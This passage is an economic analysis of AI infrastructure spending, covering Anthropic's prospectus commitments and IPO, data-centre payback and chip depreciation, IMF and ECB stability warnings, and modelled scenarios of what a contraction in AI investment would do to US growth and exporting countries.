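The most detailed public account of a developer's finances is Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic filed this updated prospectus on 2 November, before selling shares to the public. It disclosed $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A second update on 10 November raised the total.

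| Anthropic's commitments | 2 November | 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $895.4 billion | $900.9 billion |
| Due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 | $69.8 billion | $70.7 billion |
| Due by the end of 2030 | $447.5 billion | $451.6 billion |

The figures for 2 November come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), and the later ones from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Nearly all of the remaining commitments fall between 2031 and 2045.

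The payments stretch over almost 20 years, so comparing the total with one year's revenue makes the burden look far worse than it is. About $214 billion of the first total, or 24%, is for contracts that Anthropic can end or that start only if certain conditions are met. But some of the contracts require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity, and the company expects to pay another $150–175 billion under agreements with no fixed amounts.

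The payments due soon are a better test. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion is an annual rate of about $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due over the following year. After that, the commitments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. To spend no more than half of its revenue on computing in those years, Anthropic would need average revenue of $234 billion a year, or 3.5 times the current pace. If revenue kept growing at the third quarter's rate of 47% a quarter, it would reach that level in less than a year. At 10% a quarter, it would take a little over three years, and most of the payments would be due before then.

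Anthropic has committed to pay cloud providers much more than its customers have committed to pay it. At the end of June, it had about $10.8 billion of signed orders yet to fulfil, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). It had committed at least $475 billion to cloud providers, including $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business. Many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

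Kahn also reported Anthropic's statement that it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing. In the first half of 2026, however, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, against revenue of $16.3 billion, or about $1.35 of revenue for each dollar spent. The two-dollar figure probably leaves out some of the research spending.

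In the third quarter Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company mainly blamed $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. The donation charges used no cash in the quarter, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. It would also have broken even if it had paid 12% less for the short-term computing. The loss therefore does not show that Anthropic loses money on its customers, although price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

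The net loss, $23.3 billion, is even easier to misread, because about $21.9 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar contracts, which investors can exchange for shares. Investors raised their estimate of Anthropic's value, which made those contracts worth more to their holders, and accountants record that increase as a cost to the company.

### The listing

On 18 November Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The price was above the $70–78 range it had filed the day before (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares opened the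 next day at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They fell 8.5% on 20 November, the worst day of the autumn market decline.

Existing shareholders planned to sell about 3% of the shares on offer, so almost all of the money went to Anthropic. The $81.3 billion would cover about 14 months of commitments at the coming year's rate. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including an undrawn credit line, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Together, the two sums equal about half of what Anthropic must pay by the end of 2030, though it would have to repay anything it drew from the credit line.

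Selling shares moves the risk from lenders to shareholders. Anthropic never has to repay the $81.3 billion, so a revenue shortfall is now less likely to cause a default and more likely to cause losses for shareholders, including suppliers that invested in the company. Anthropic's prospectus describes the holders of its non-voting shares as mainly "strategic business partners", who can lose money on the company but have almost no say in running it.

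In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic can pay. The company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and its operations had brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year. Its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. But most of the large payments begin after the period this cash flow covers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a pace it expects to beat nine times out of ten. Investors cannot check that forecast, and nobody has much experience predicting sales that grow more than tenfold in a year.

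### OpenAI's commitments

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, about 70 times its annualised revenue of about $20 billion. Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments is about 13 times its annualised revenue.

This comparison puts OpenAI at a disadvantage, because its revenue figure is almost a year older and Altman's total included plans as well as firm contracts. In February 2026, press reports put OpenAI's expected spending on computing at about $600 billion by 2030. That is close to the combined value of its contracts with Microsoft (roughly $280 billion) and Oracle (roughly $300 billion), and about a third more than Anthropic has committed to pay by 2030.

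### How quickly a server rack pays for itself

Whoever lends to a data centre needs to know how long its equipment takes to earn back its cost. The payback time, in years, is

payback = K / (R × u − O)

where K is the installed cost, R is the yearly rent at full use, u is the share of the time that customers rent the equipment, and O is the yearly running cost. Carpinelli and colleagues calculated it for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. The rack costs about $3 million, and land, building, electrical systems, cooling and other items bring the total to $4.5 million. Cloud companies' list prices in October 2025 came to between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year. Electricity, maintenance and other running costs add up to about $0.19 million.

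At the lower rent, the rack pays for itself in 4.5 / (6.6 − 0.2) = 0.7 years, or about eight months. Carpinelli and colleagues rounded this up to about a year because they left out staff, software, idle time and broken chips. They also used on-demand prices, the rates for renting without a long contract, and noted that long-term customers get discounts.

Those discounts could be large. Anthropic buys most of its computing capacity on long contracts, and it told investors that short-term capacity costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. The table repeats the calculation with lower rents and with 50% use. The last column also adds 8% interest on the unpaid balance.

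| Yearly rent at full use | Full use | Half use | Half use with 8% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.1 million | 5 months | 11 months | 12 months |
| $6.6 million | 8 months | 17 months | 19 months |
| $3.3 million | 17 months | 3.1 years | 3.7 years |
| $2.0 million | 2.5 years | 5.6 years | 7.8 years |

Halving either the rent or the use roughly doubles the payback time. Halving both more than quadruples it, because running costs take a larger share of the reduced income. Interest adds a month or two when rents are high but more than two years when they are low. Electricity matters much less than rent. Doubling its price would add about $0.1 million a year to costs, which would lengthen the payback at the $6.6 million rent by less than a week.

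A rent of $2.0 million may be less extreme than it sounds, since it works out at about $3.17 an hour for each chip, compared with $10.50 at the $6.6 million rent. Demand in 2026 has been strong enough for Anthropic to pay extra for capacity at short notice, so half use looks unlikely for now. It would become more likely if many of the data centres companies are now building opened just as demand slowed.

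Quick repayment for a data centre's owner also does not prove that AI makes money for everyone involved. The rent that repays the owner in a year is a cost for the developer that uses the data centre. If the developer pays that rent with investors' money, the owner recovers its investment quickly while the developer's investors still wait for a return.

### How long AI chips keep their value

A rack that takes 7.8 years to pay for itself loses money if its chips are worthless after five. Companies spread the cost of equipment over its expected life, and the yearly charge, called depreciation, reduces their reported profit. A company with $100 billion of servers would charge $16.7 billion a year if it expected them to last six years and $33.3 billion if it expected three. It would have the same cash either way, but its reported annual profit before tax would differ by almost $17 billion.

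Critics think the companies overestimate how long their servers and chips will stay useful. Nvidia releases faster chips almost every year, and constant heat may make heavily used chips fail sooner. The investor Michael Burry estimated in November 2025 that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. In early 2025, Amazon and Meta changed their estimates of server life in opposite directions. Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the fast pace of AI development, while Meta extended its estimate for most servers to five and a half years.

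Defenders answer that owners can move older chips from training models to easier work, such as answering routine questions. Carpinelli and colleagues found this plausible. They also argued that quick payback reduces the danger, because a chip that earns back its cost in a year can become obsolete in three and still make a profit. Their argument holds only at the rents they used. If the rent is $2.0 million and the chips are in use half the time, the accounting question matters most.

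High rents for older chips in 2026 would only partly support the defenders, because a shortage raises the price of almost any working chip. Rents after supply catches up will be a better test. Broadcom has sided with the defenders, since its guarantee in the Anthropic chip lease includes support for the chips' future value, according to Augment.

Carpinelli and colleagues thought there was better reason to worry that owners must replace chips often, which leaves less cash for shareholders or for repaying debt even if the chips are profitable. Wang and Chen reported a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $765 billion in AI-related capex for 2026. If companies kept spending that much each year on equipment that lasted five years, depreciation would also reach $765 billion a year. Customers would have to pay that much plus running costs before the investment earned a profit. At its third-quarter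 pace, the whole cloud infrastructure market, including ordinary web hosting, took in about $670 billion a year. The gap is smaller than it looks because Meta and Google also use AI to sell advertising, which does not count as cloud revenue.

### What the IMF and the ECB found

Neither institution predicted a crisis. The IMF's main concern about AI in its October 2026 report on financial stability was that weaker investment or profits could cause AI asset prices to fall, and that debt and concentrated holdings would make the fall worse. *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026) reported the IMF's view that such risks need not threaten the financial system by themselves but could if weaknesses in the markets amplified them. Two of those weaknesses are investors who borrow to buy AI shares and funds that promise quick withdrawals while holding loans they cannot sell quickly. Both can be forced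 to sell when prices fall, which pushes prices down further.

Vamvakidis and Wu added that if a developer funded by its suppliers ran into difficulty, the debt behind those deals would also become riskier.

The ECB went further in November, warning in its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that AI firms were taking on more balance-sheet debt and that circular financing made it hard to judge true demand. According to Lichtenberg's *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (2026), officials counted more than $4 trillion of AI commitments that do not appear on large technology companies' balance sheets and compared the shift into debt with the dot-com and subprime bubbles. More debt also means that a change in market mood could cause losses beyond the stock market, as The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and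 AI market turmoil* (2026) reported. The ECB thought competition from cheaper AI models could be one cause of such a change.

The $4 trillion includes payments that companies have promised to make but do not yet owe. A company that has agreed to rent a data centre, for example, owes nothing until the building is ready, and it may be able to cancel. The total equals five years of the hyperscalers' spending at about $800 billion a year, which they would expect to pay partly from future earnings. Investors who look only at a company's reported debt would still miss most of what it has promised to pay.

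AI investment resembles subprime lending more in how it is financed than in who is borrowing. Before 2008, separate vehicles also held assets and debts that investors found hard to see, and banks had to take back some of the losses. But the borrowers then were households with modest incomes, whereas many of today's are among the most profitable companies in the world. Wang and Chen noted that the AI boom had not led to widespread household borrowing, as a housing bubble does. They considered the hyperscalers' balance sheets strong and saw more danger among data centre developers, which face power shortages and uncertainty about how long chips will last.

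A rough calculation supports them on the largest firms. If the five largest hyperscalers borrowed $200 billion at 6%, the interest would be $12 billion a year, about 2% of the cash their operations produced in the periods shown earlier. The firms could borrow that much each year for several years before interest became a serious burden, even if the new data centres earned little.

Smaller companies have no such cushion, and larger companies can end up responsible for their debts. Meta's rent repays the lenders to its Louisiana data centre, and Broadcom has promised to cover lenders to the Anthropic chip vehicle. CoreWeave's loans depend on customers such as Microsoft renewing their contracts. If those customers didn't renew, the lenders, many of which are not banks, would bear the losses, while the hyperscalers would save money.

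## Estimating what a contraction would do

If companies cut their spending on data centres, their lenders and shareholders would lose money, but the harm to the wider economy would depend on how far the cut spread. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) noted in April that even if AI made the economy more productive, stronger competition could lower the profits AI companies expect, which could reduce investment and cause an abrupt market fall.

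Economists study such an event with a scenario, which starts from an assumed shock and follows its effects in order:

1. Companies cut AI-related investment.
2. Imports of servers and chips fall with it.
3. Builders and American suppliers lose work.
4. Share prices fall and households spend less.
5. Lenders charge more, so companies outside AI invest less.
6. The Federal Reserve changes interest rates.

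Much of the initial cut in spending would reduce imports rather than US output. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, put spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year. He assumed that imports supply 75% of the extra spending since the boom began, with import shares of about 90% for computers, 80% for communications equipment and 10% for construction. Cancelling $100 of that extra spending would directly reduce US output by about $25. The loss could be somewhat larger, because the national accounts may miss part of Nvidia's profit on the chips in imported servers.

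Lenders matter more than they did two years ago. The largest AI companies paid for their data centres almost entirely from earnings until late 2025, according to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026).

The Federal Reserve has usually cut interest rates when share prices fell. Since 1994, a 10% fall has predicted a cut of 0.32 percentage points at its next meeting and larger cuts later, according to research by Anna Cieslak and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen described in NBER's *Why Does the Federal Reserve React to Market Downturns?*. By that rule, the S&P 500's 11.6% fall in autumn 2026 would have led to a cut of about 0.37 points, but traders expected an increase. Inflation had accelerated in October, and many Fed officials signalled support for higher rates (Rugaber 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*).

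Many of the same officials blame data centre construction for some of the inflation. A contraction would remove that pressure, so the Fed could probably cut rates sooner than today's inflation would imply, though expensive oil would still limit the cuts. In November Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman, described a scenario in which disappointing returns on AI lower share prices, slow the economy and raise unemployment. He said Fed staff had begun to evaluate scenarios for AI.

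### A moderate case and a severe case

Both cases below start from GDP of $31 trillion and growth of 2.3%, the IMF's forecast for 2027. They assume that households own $50 trillion of shares and cut yearly spending by 2.7 cents for each dollar their shares lose, and that a tenth of the lost spending would have gone to imports. They use Goldman Sachs's ratio of $10 billion of lost investment for each 0.05-point rise in other companies' borrowing costs, and assume that a quarter of this investment would have gone to imports.

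| Step | Moderate case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and their equipment | Falls 20%, or $168 billion | Falls 50%, or $420 billion |
| Imports of that equipment | Fall $126 billion | Fall $315 billion |
| Software, about $750 billion a year | No change | Falls 10%, or $75 billion |
| Direct loss of US output | $42 billion | $180 billion |
| Share prices | Fall 15%, or $7.5 trillion | Fall 35%, or $17.5 trillion |
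| Household spending on US output | Falls $182 billion | Falls $425 billion |
| Other companies' borrowing costs | Rise 0.5 points | Rise 1.5 points |
| Other investment in US output | Falls $75 billion | Falls $225 billion |
| Total of the three US losses | $299 billion | $830 billion |
| Multiplier | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Share of the loss that lower interest rates recover | One third | One quarter |
| Final loss | $250 billion, 0.8% of GDP | $930 billion, 3.0% of GDP |
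| GDP growth over the year | 1.5% | −0.7% |

The moderate case is a slowdown, and the severe case is a recession. If each job supports about $200,000 of output, the direct loss would eliminate about 210,000 jobs at builders and suppliers in the moderate case and 900,000 in the severe one. Those are upper estimates because companies often reduce hours and accept lower profits before they cut staff. In Furman's results, each 1% of GDP lost goes with a rise of about half a percentage point in the unemployment rate, so the total loss would raise the rate by about 0.4 points in the moderate case and 1.5 in the severe one.

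Several of these assumptions are judgements, especially the size of the falls and the share of the loss that lower interest rates recover. The table also puts the whole effect into one year, but households usually take longer to adjust, so the first year would probably be milder and the second worse. Changing one assumption at a time in the severe case shows which ones matter.

| Change to the severe case | GDP growth over the year |
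|---|---|
| None | −0.7% |
| Households cut spending by 1 cent per dollar | 0.3% |
| Households cut spending by 5 cents per dollar | −2.0% |
| Lower interest rates recover half of the loss | 0.3% |
| Imports supply half of the equipment instead of 75% | −1.1% |
| Share prices do not fall | 0.8% |
| Share prices do not fall and lenders do not tighten | 1.6% |

Halving data centre investment would not by itself cause a recession, even if software investment also fell by 10%. The economy would shrink only if the stock market also fell sharply and credit tightened. The effect of a contraction depends more on how strongly households react to losses on their shares than on how much of the equipment the United States imports, although much of the debate about AI's contribution to growth has been about imports.

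### Scenarios that economists have published

Furman used FRB/US, a model of the US economy that Fed staff have relied on for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. About 60 of its 284 equations are estimated from past data. He fed in the boom's extra investment, measured against the 2015–2022 trend. This had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, and in the model it raised GDP by about 0.3%. Adding the rise in share prices brought the effect to 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

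FRB/US responds in nearly the same way to increases and decreases, so Furman could also use it to estimate the effect of a reversal. He estimated that if the data centre boom ended and the gains on AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. That loss would be far smaller than in a recession, but he stressed that FRB/US is only one model and questioned whether its prediction is right.

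The loss would be larger if the boom lasted longer. Furman estimated that AI investment alone would raise GDP by 0.7% by the end of 2028 if it kept growing by half a percent of GDP a year. A reversal then could undo a gain more than twice as large as today's.

The model's biggest weakness for estimating a contraction is that it treats a contraction as nearly the reverse of a boom. A boom builds up over years as companies find sites and order chips, but a lender can refuse a loan in a day. The model's equations were also estimated from decades of data in which booms of this size were rare, so Furman's estimate fits an orderly end to the boom better than a panic.

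The IMF's best-known scenario is also mild. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (January 2026) forecast world growth of 3.3% for 2026. IMF economists estimated that a "moderate" fall in share prices would reduce this to 2.9%, according to *IMF keeps Thailand at 1.6% growth; warns on AI stocks bubble* (Nation Thailand, 2026). *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (Adrian and Gourinchas, 2026) traces the estimate to a scenario the IMF had published three months earlier.

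In the scenario in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2025), the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments rises by 0.5 percentage points in advanced economies and China, and by a full point in other emerging markets. US share prices fall modestly, partly because investors mark down AI companies. The strain lasts for two years. The IMF published a combined estimate for this strain and a separate rise in government bond yields, which together cut world GDP by 0.6% in 2026. The 0.4 points presumably leave out most of the effect of bond yields.

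The 0.4 points is a figure for the world, not the United States, and comes from a scenario that does not include a collapse in data centre construction, though people sometimes quote it as the effect of an AI crash. Adrian and Gourinchas also described a worse case, in which productivity would disappoint, the market would fall further, and the losses would be concentrated in the United States and Asia. Foreigners own more American shares than they did a decade ago, so a crash would also reduce spending abroad.

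By October 2026 the IMF had changed its forecasts for world growth to 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) attributes the slight improvement largely to AI investment. According to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026), the forecasts already assume that the boom in AI demand will moderate, so a gentle slowdown in AI spending would not be a reason to lower them. January's 0.4 points were measured against an earlier forecast, so subtracting them from the October forecast would mix two baselines.

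The Atlanta Fed economists Mitra and Rapach examined much larger market falls, of 25%, 35% or 50% in the S&P 500. They counted a fall of at least 25% as a serious risk and found five since the mid-twentieth century. To calculate the fall in consumption, they multiplied the loss of wealth by their estimate of how strongly households respond to it. They concluded that the declines in consumption would be large by historical standards and would have important consequences for the business cycle.

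The table below shows the scale of such falls. Its figures assume, as in the two cases above, that households own $50 trillion of shares and spend $21 trillion a year. The figures are not Mitra and Rapach's.

| Fall in share prices | Lost wealth | Spending cut at 1 cent | Spending cut at 2.7 cents | Spending cut at 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $12.5 trillion | 0.6% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| 35% | $17.5 trillion | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
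| 50% | $25 trillion | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.0% |

Even the smallest of these falls is more than twice as deep as the one in autumn 2026. Consumer spending had been growing at about 2.5% a year. If each dollar of lost wealth cuts spending by 2.7 cents, a 25% fall would slow that growth to about 1%, and a 50% fall would make spending shrink.

### Why economists disagree

Menzie Chinn wrote in Econbrowser that there was a sort of consensus that lost stock market wealth would not by itself make GDP shrink, and he cited an analysis by Morningstar. His own calculation, for a $3 trillion loss, and Furman's do not contradict the severe case here, because both assume much smaller losses of wealth.

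In *After the Bubble Bursts*, Krugman (2026) argues that if AI is a bubble, its end will almost surely cause a recession, probably one worse than the slump that followed the 1990s technology boom. He expects a slow recovery, with unemployment raised for several years, and a policy response too weak to prevent the pain. His argument is explicitly conditional and does not settle whether AI is a bubble.

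Krugman draws on the history of burst bubbles. The end of the dot-com boom caused a short recession, while the end of the housing boom caused a very deep one because millions of households and many banks had borrowed against houses that lost value. An AI bust would look more like the housing crash if the losses reached banks or other lenders that people need for ordinary credit. Economists also disagree about whether that would happen. Bivens wrote that he saw little financial fragility large enough to matter to the whole economy.

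Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, who studies property finance at Columbia University, makes a different argument that US growth depends heavily on AI. Columbia Business School reported his estimate that AI infrastructure drove nearly all US growth by late 2025, and quoted him as saying that the country would "basically be in a recession right now without data centers". The recession claim is hard to defend after subtracting imports, which lowers AI's contribution in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 0.14 percentage points in the Federal Reserve staff figures. By simple subtraction, growth without AI would have been close to zero that quarter, but one quarter without growth is not a recession, and some of the money would have gone to other projects.

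The Wall Street Journal reported in late November that the economy would take "a painful hit" from an AI bust, but that economists, executives and financiers still disagreed about the size of the hit. It added that many thought a significant contraction in AI investment could cripple growth even without a crash, according to Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026).

Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026) published six comments from finance experts surveyed by the University of Chicago's Clark Center. One survey question was whether the money invested in AI puts the economy at risk. Loretta Mester of the University of Pennsylvania agreed that it does, citing the hyperscalers' weight in stock indexes, their growing debt and suppliers that fund their customers. Steve Kaplan of Chicago Booth also agreed but thought the expected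 benefits justified the risk. John Cochrane of Stanford disagreed because he thinks the biggest dangers are those that hit many industries at once, such as war or a financial crisis.

Cochrane's point is fair for a single industry. It applies less well if a fall in AI shares can reduce the wealth of most investors, and the market fall of November 2026 reached all 11 sectors of the S&P 500 on at least one day, though worries about interest rates explain much of that.

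The panel also considered whether the circular flow of money within the industry adds to the risk. Darrell Duffie of Stanford thought it makes the system more fragile. Jonathan Parker of MIT argued that when chip suppliers fund their own customers, they keep losses inside the industry and away from banks and pension funds. Campbell Harvey of Duke was uncertain. He noted that such lending was a problem at the telephone equipment makers Lucent and Nortel in 1999, but that Nvidia's is small compared with its cash flow and its balance sheet is much stronger than Lucent's was.

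Parker is probably right about the money Nvidia puts in, since its shareholders would take that loss. His argument does not cover the debt, which was more than twice as large as the equity in the deals the IMF reviewed. Insurers and pension funds probably provided some of that debt.

### The dot-com bust, 2000 to 2002

The S&P 500 fell by 49% between March 2000 and October 2002, and the Nasdaq Composite fell by 78%. The S&P 500 did not pass its old record until 2007, and the Nasdaq did not pass its own until 2015.

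The 2001 recession lasted only from March to November, and GDP still grew by about 1% that year. The weakness was mainly in business investment, which, adjusted for inflation, fell by about 2% in 2001 and 7% in 2002, while consumer spending grew by about 2.5% a year. Households kept spending partly because the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001 and to 1% by 2003, and because Congress cut taxes. The lower rates also helped home building.

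Jobs recovered much more slowly than GDP. Unemployment rose from 3.9% at the end of 2000 to 6.3% in June 2003, and the number of jobs did not return to its earlier peak until 2005. Krugman expects the same pattern this time, with GDP recovering while workers still struggle. However, Matray (2026), in *What Happened to Workers Who Joined the Last Tech Boom?*, written for the Atlanta Fed, found that outcomes varied widely among people who had joined that boom.

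| | Dot-com bust | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of US shares compared with yearly output | 132% in 2001 | 226% in January 2026 |
| Overvaluation of US shares, by the IMF's estimate | Used as the yardstick | About half as large |
| Profits of the leading companies | Many internet start-ups made none | Very high at Nvidia and the hyperscalers, doubtful at model developers |
| Debt | Telephone and cable companies borrowed heavily | Growing quickly, from a low level at the hyperscalers |
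| Room for interest rate cuts | Large | Limited by rising inflation |

Adrian and Gourinchas make two comparisons with the dot-com bust, and a rough calculation from their market figures shows that the two nearly cancel. In that bust, shares fell 49% from a value of 132% of output, destroying wealth worth about 65% of a year's output. The same fall from 226% would destroy wealth worth 111%. But if shares are only half as overvalued as in the dot-com bust, and the fall is therefore half as deep, the loss would be about 55%, a little less than it was then.

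This estimate could easily be too low. Share prices often fall further than overvaluation alone would justify. The 132% figure is also for 2001, when prices had already started to drop, so the comparison exaggerates how much larger the market has become. However, a hyperscaler that stopped building would still earn large profits from advertising, office software and ordinary cloud computing, whereas many internet companies in 2000 had no business to fall back on.

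The Federal Reserve has less room to cut interest rates than in 2001, when it could lower them by 4.75 percentage points within a year without worrying much about inflation. In October 2026, the IMF expected that US core inflation, which excludes food and energy, would not return to 2% until mid-2028, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026).

### The countries that would lose the orders

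Imports reduce the effect of a contraction on US GDP because foreign suppliers bear part of the loss. In the severe case, US imports of equipment would fall by $315 billion. That is more than 40% of the computers, peripherals and semiconductors the country was importing in mid-2026, which Knightley reported at a rate of about $720 billion a year.

The United States and China together account for more than three-quarters of net import demand for chips and other AI equipment, Kurtenbach reported. If American orders fell, suppliers would have few other customers large enough to replace them. The IMF had raised its growth forecasts for South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand, among other countries, because they sell AI hardware, Lawder reported. These countries would probably face some of the largest downgrades if demand fell. Growth has also become more concentrated, with 32 economies producing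 95% of the world's growth by the IMF's count, down from 54 in April.

The loss to each country depends on how much of the work it does itself. Suppose a Mexican factory assembles a $300,000 server from $270,000 of imported parts, mostly chips from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. If the buyer cancels, Mexico's exports fall by $300,000 but its GDP falls by only $30,000. The makers of the parts lose much more income, although their recorded shipments to the United States may not change.

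| Country | What it supplies | Dependence in 2025 | What a contraction would hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Advanced chips and servers | About 31% of exports went to the United States, and GDP grew by more than 8% | Output, profits and investment in new chip plants |
| South Korea | Memory chips | Semiconductors were about a quarter of exports | Prices first, then profits and tax revenue |
| Mexico | Server assembly | More than 80% of exports went to the United States | Factory jobs, with a smaller loss of GDP |
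| Vietnam | Server and electronics assembly | Computers and electronics were more than a fifth of exports | Factory jobs, with a smaller loss of GDP |

The shares in the table include ordinary electronics, so they are upper limits on each country's dependence on AI in 2025. South Korea's share has probably risen since then, because memory prices have soared while the quantity sold has barely changed. A fall in those prices could remove much of the country's export income even if its factories kept producing as much. Mexico also has a large car export industry, but Taiwan has no other export industry comparable to chips.

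These losses would also hurt the United States slightly, because poorer customers buy fewer American exports. American chip designers would also lose income from every chip that TSMC no longer makes for them.

### Signs that investment is contracting

Unlike a market fall, which is visible within seconds, a fall in investment appears slowly and in several places. By 8 November, shares in the hyperscalers had fallen 27% from their peak, and insurance against default on AI companies' bonds had become much more expensive, according to Krugman. Both are signs that money is becoming harder to raise. The table lists measures of the investment itself.

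| Measure | What a contraction would look like | Latest reading in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capex plans | Hyperscalers plan to spend less than in the year before | Nvidia expected their spending to rise from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027 |
| Data centre construction | Monthly spending falls for several months | Up 8.6% in September |
| Server and chip orders | Nvidia's data centre sales and US imports of equipment fall | Sales of $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October, and higher imports of capital goods in October |
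| Memory prices | Prices of South Korean DRAM exports fall | Up 21% between December 2025 and May 2026, with industry revenue up another 24.5% in the third quarter |
| Chip rental rates | Short-term rates drop to or below those of long contracts | Anthropic paid significantly more for short-term capacity than under its long contracts |

None of these measures showed a contraction. Goldman Sachs projected in August that the world would spend more than $1 trillion on AI in 2026, Chicago Booth Review reported. Furman wrote in early November that analysts' forecasts kept rising, though he added that recent events might change them. Nearly all of the measures cover the period before the worst days of the market fall, so they cannot show whether companies have since changed their plans.

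Spending can still grow when companies cut their plans. If the hyperscalers spent $1 trillion in 2027 instead of $1.3 trillion, the press would call it a cut, but spending would still be a quarter higher than in 2026. It would contract only if it fell below the 2026 level of $800 billion.

Each measure can also be misleading by itself. Soto and colleagues note that slower investment could mean that companies have built enough, expect lower returns, or find it harder to raise money. They add that if capex rose while construction stopped growing, the cause might be a shortage of supplies or a move towards software. Hyperscalers increasingly lease their data centres, so their own capex could fall while total construction held up.

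Short-term rental rates would probably fall first, possibly within weeks, because customers can stop renting when a contract ends. Memory prices should follow as buyers postpone orders. Construction would be among the last to fall, since owners usually finish buildings that are nearly complete. Soto and colleagues nevertheless treat construction as an early sign of demand for computers, which arrive once the building is ready. A drop in new projects would therefore be a better guide to the following year than to the current one.

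Memory prices can fall because of new factories or weak demand, so the cause is usually hard to tell. But the main new plants are not due to start production until 2028, so if South Korean DRAM prices fell sharply in 2027, weak demand would be the more likely explanation. Before then, the hyperscalers' annual results, which usually appear in late January and early February, should give the first full account of whether the market fall has changed their plans.

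## Deciding what governments should do about the dependence

Politicians have used the danger of a contraction in arguments about regulation. On 24 November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that a reversal of AI-related investment would risk a recession. He cited a Wall Street Journal report that this investment had produced nearly half of GDP growth in the first half of the year. Asianet Newsable's *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts* (2025) omitted the word "growth" and put the investment at nearly half of GDP, at least ten times its real size.

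Sacks left the post in March 2026 and went further in May, writing that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy", according to *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026). He had used the same reasoning in office, when he warned lawmakers at a meeting that slowing AI would damage growth. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that weakened state AI rules and called for companies to be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" (Fortune, 2026).

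### Growth as an argument against rules

There is a case against slowing AI even without Sacks's exaggeration. Investment outside AI is weak, so little else could quickly replace the lost orders. AI share prices would fall as soon as a strict rule looked likely, and households would then spend less, perhaps before any builder had lost work. The Federal Reserve might be slow to help because inflation is high. A government would face this damage within a year or two, while the rule's benefits might take much longer to appear.

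Some forecasters have supported parts of this case. Deutsche Bank analysts wrote in 2025 that the United States would have been close to recession that year without technology spending (Fortune, 2025). Oxford Economics estimated that a technology downturn could pull growth below 1% (Pringle, 2025, *America is ‘flirting with recession’ if tech investment slows*).

Sacks's own claim that AI supplied 75% of growth in the first quarter of 2026 is poorly supported. Bove reached a similar share by adding up information processing equipment, software, and research and development, which contributed 1.52 percentage points of the 2% growth that BEA first reported. That broad sum does not subtract imports. The Federal Reserve staff figure, which does, is only 35% of the revised growth rate. Even without those 1.52 points, and with nothing replacing them, the economy would still have grown at about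 0.5%.

Stopping progress in AI is also different from stopping investment in it, because companies would still rent computing to run existing models even if developers could not train more capable ones. A duty to publish safety tests might cost a developer a few million dollars a year, in an industry that invests hundreds of billions, while a ban on new data centres could remove much of that spending. Sacks did not distinguish between such rules, though the growth argument is a serious objection to the ban and a very weak one to the reporting duty.

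### Dependence as an argument for acting early

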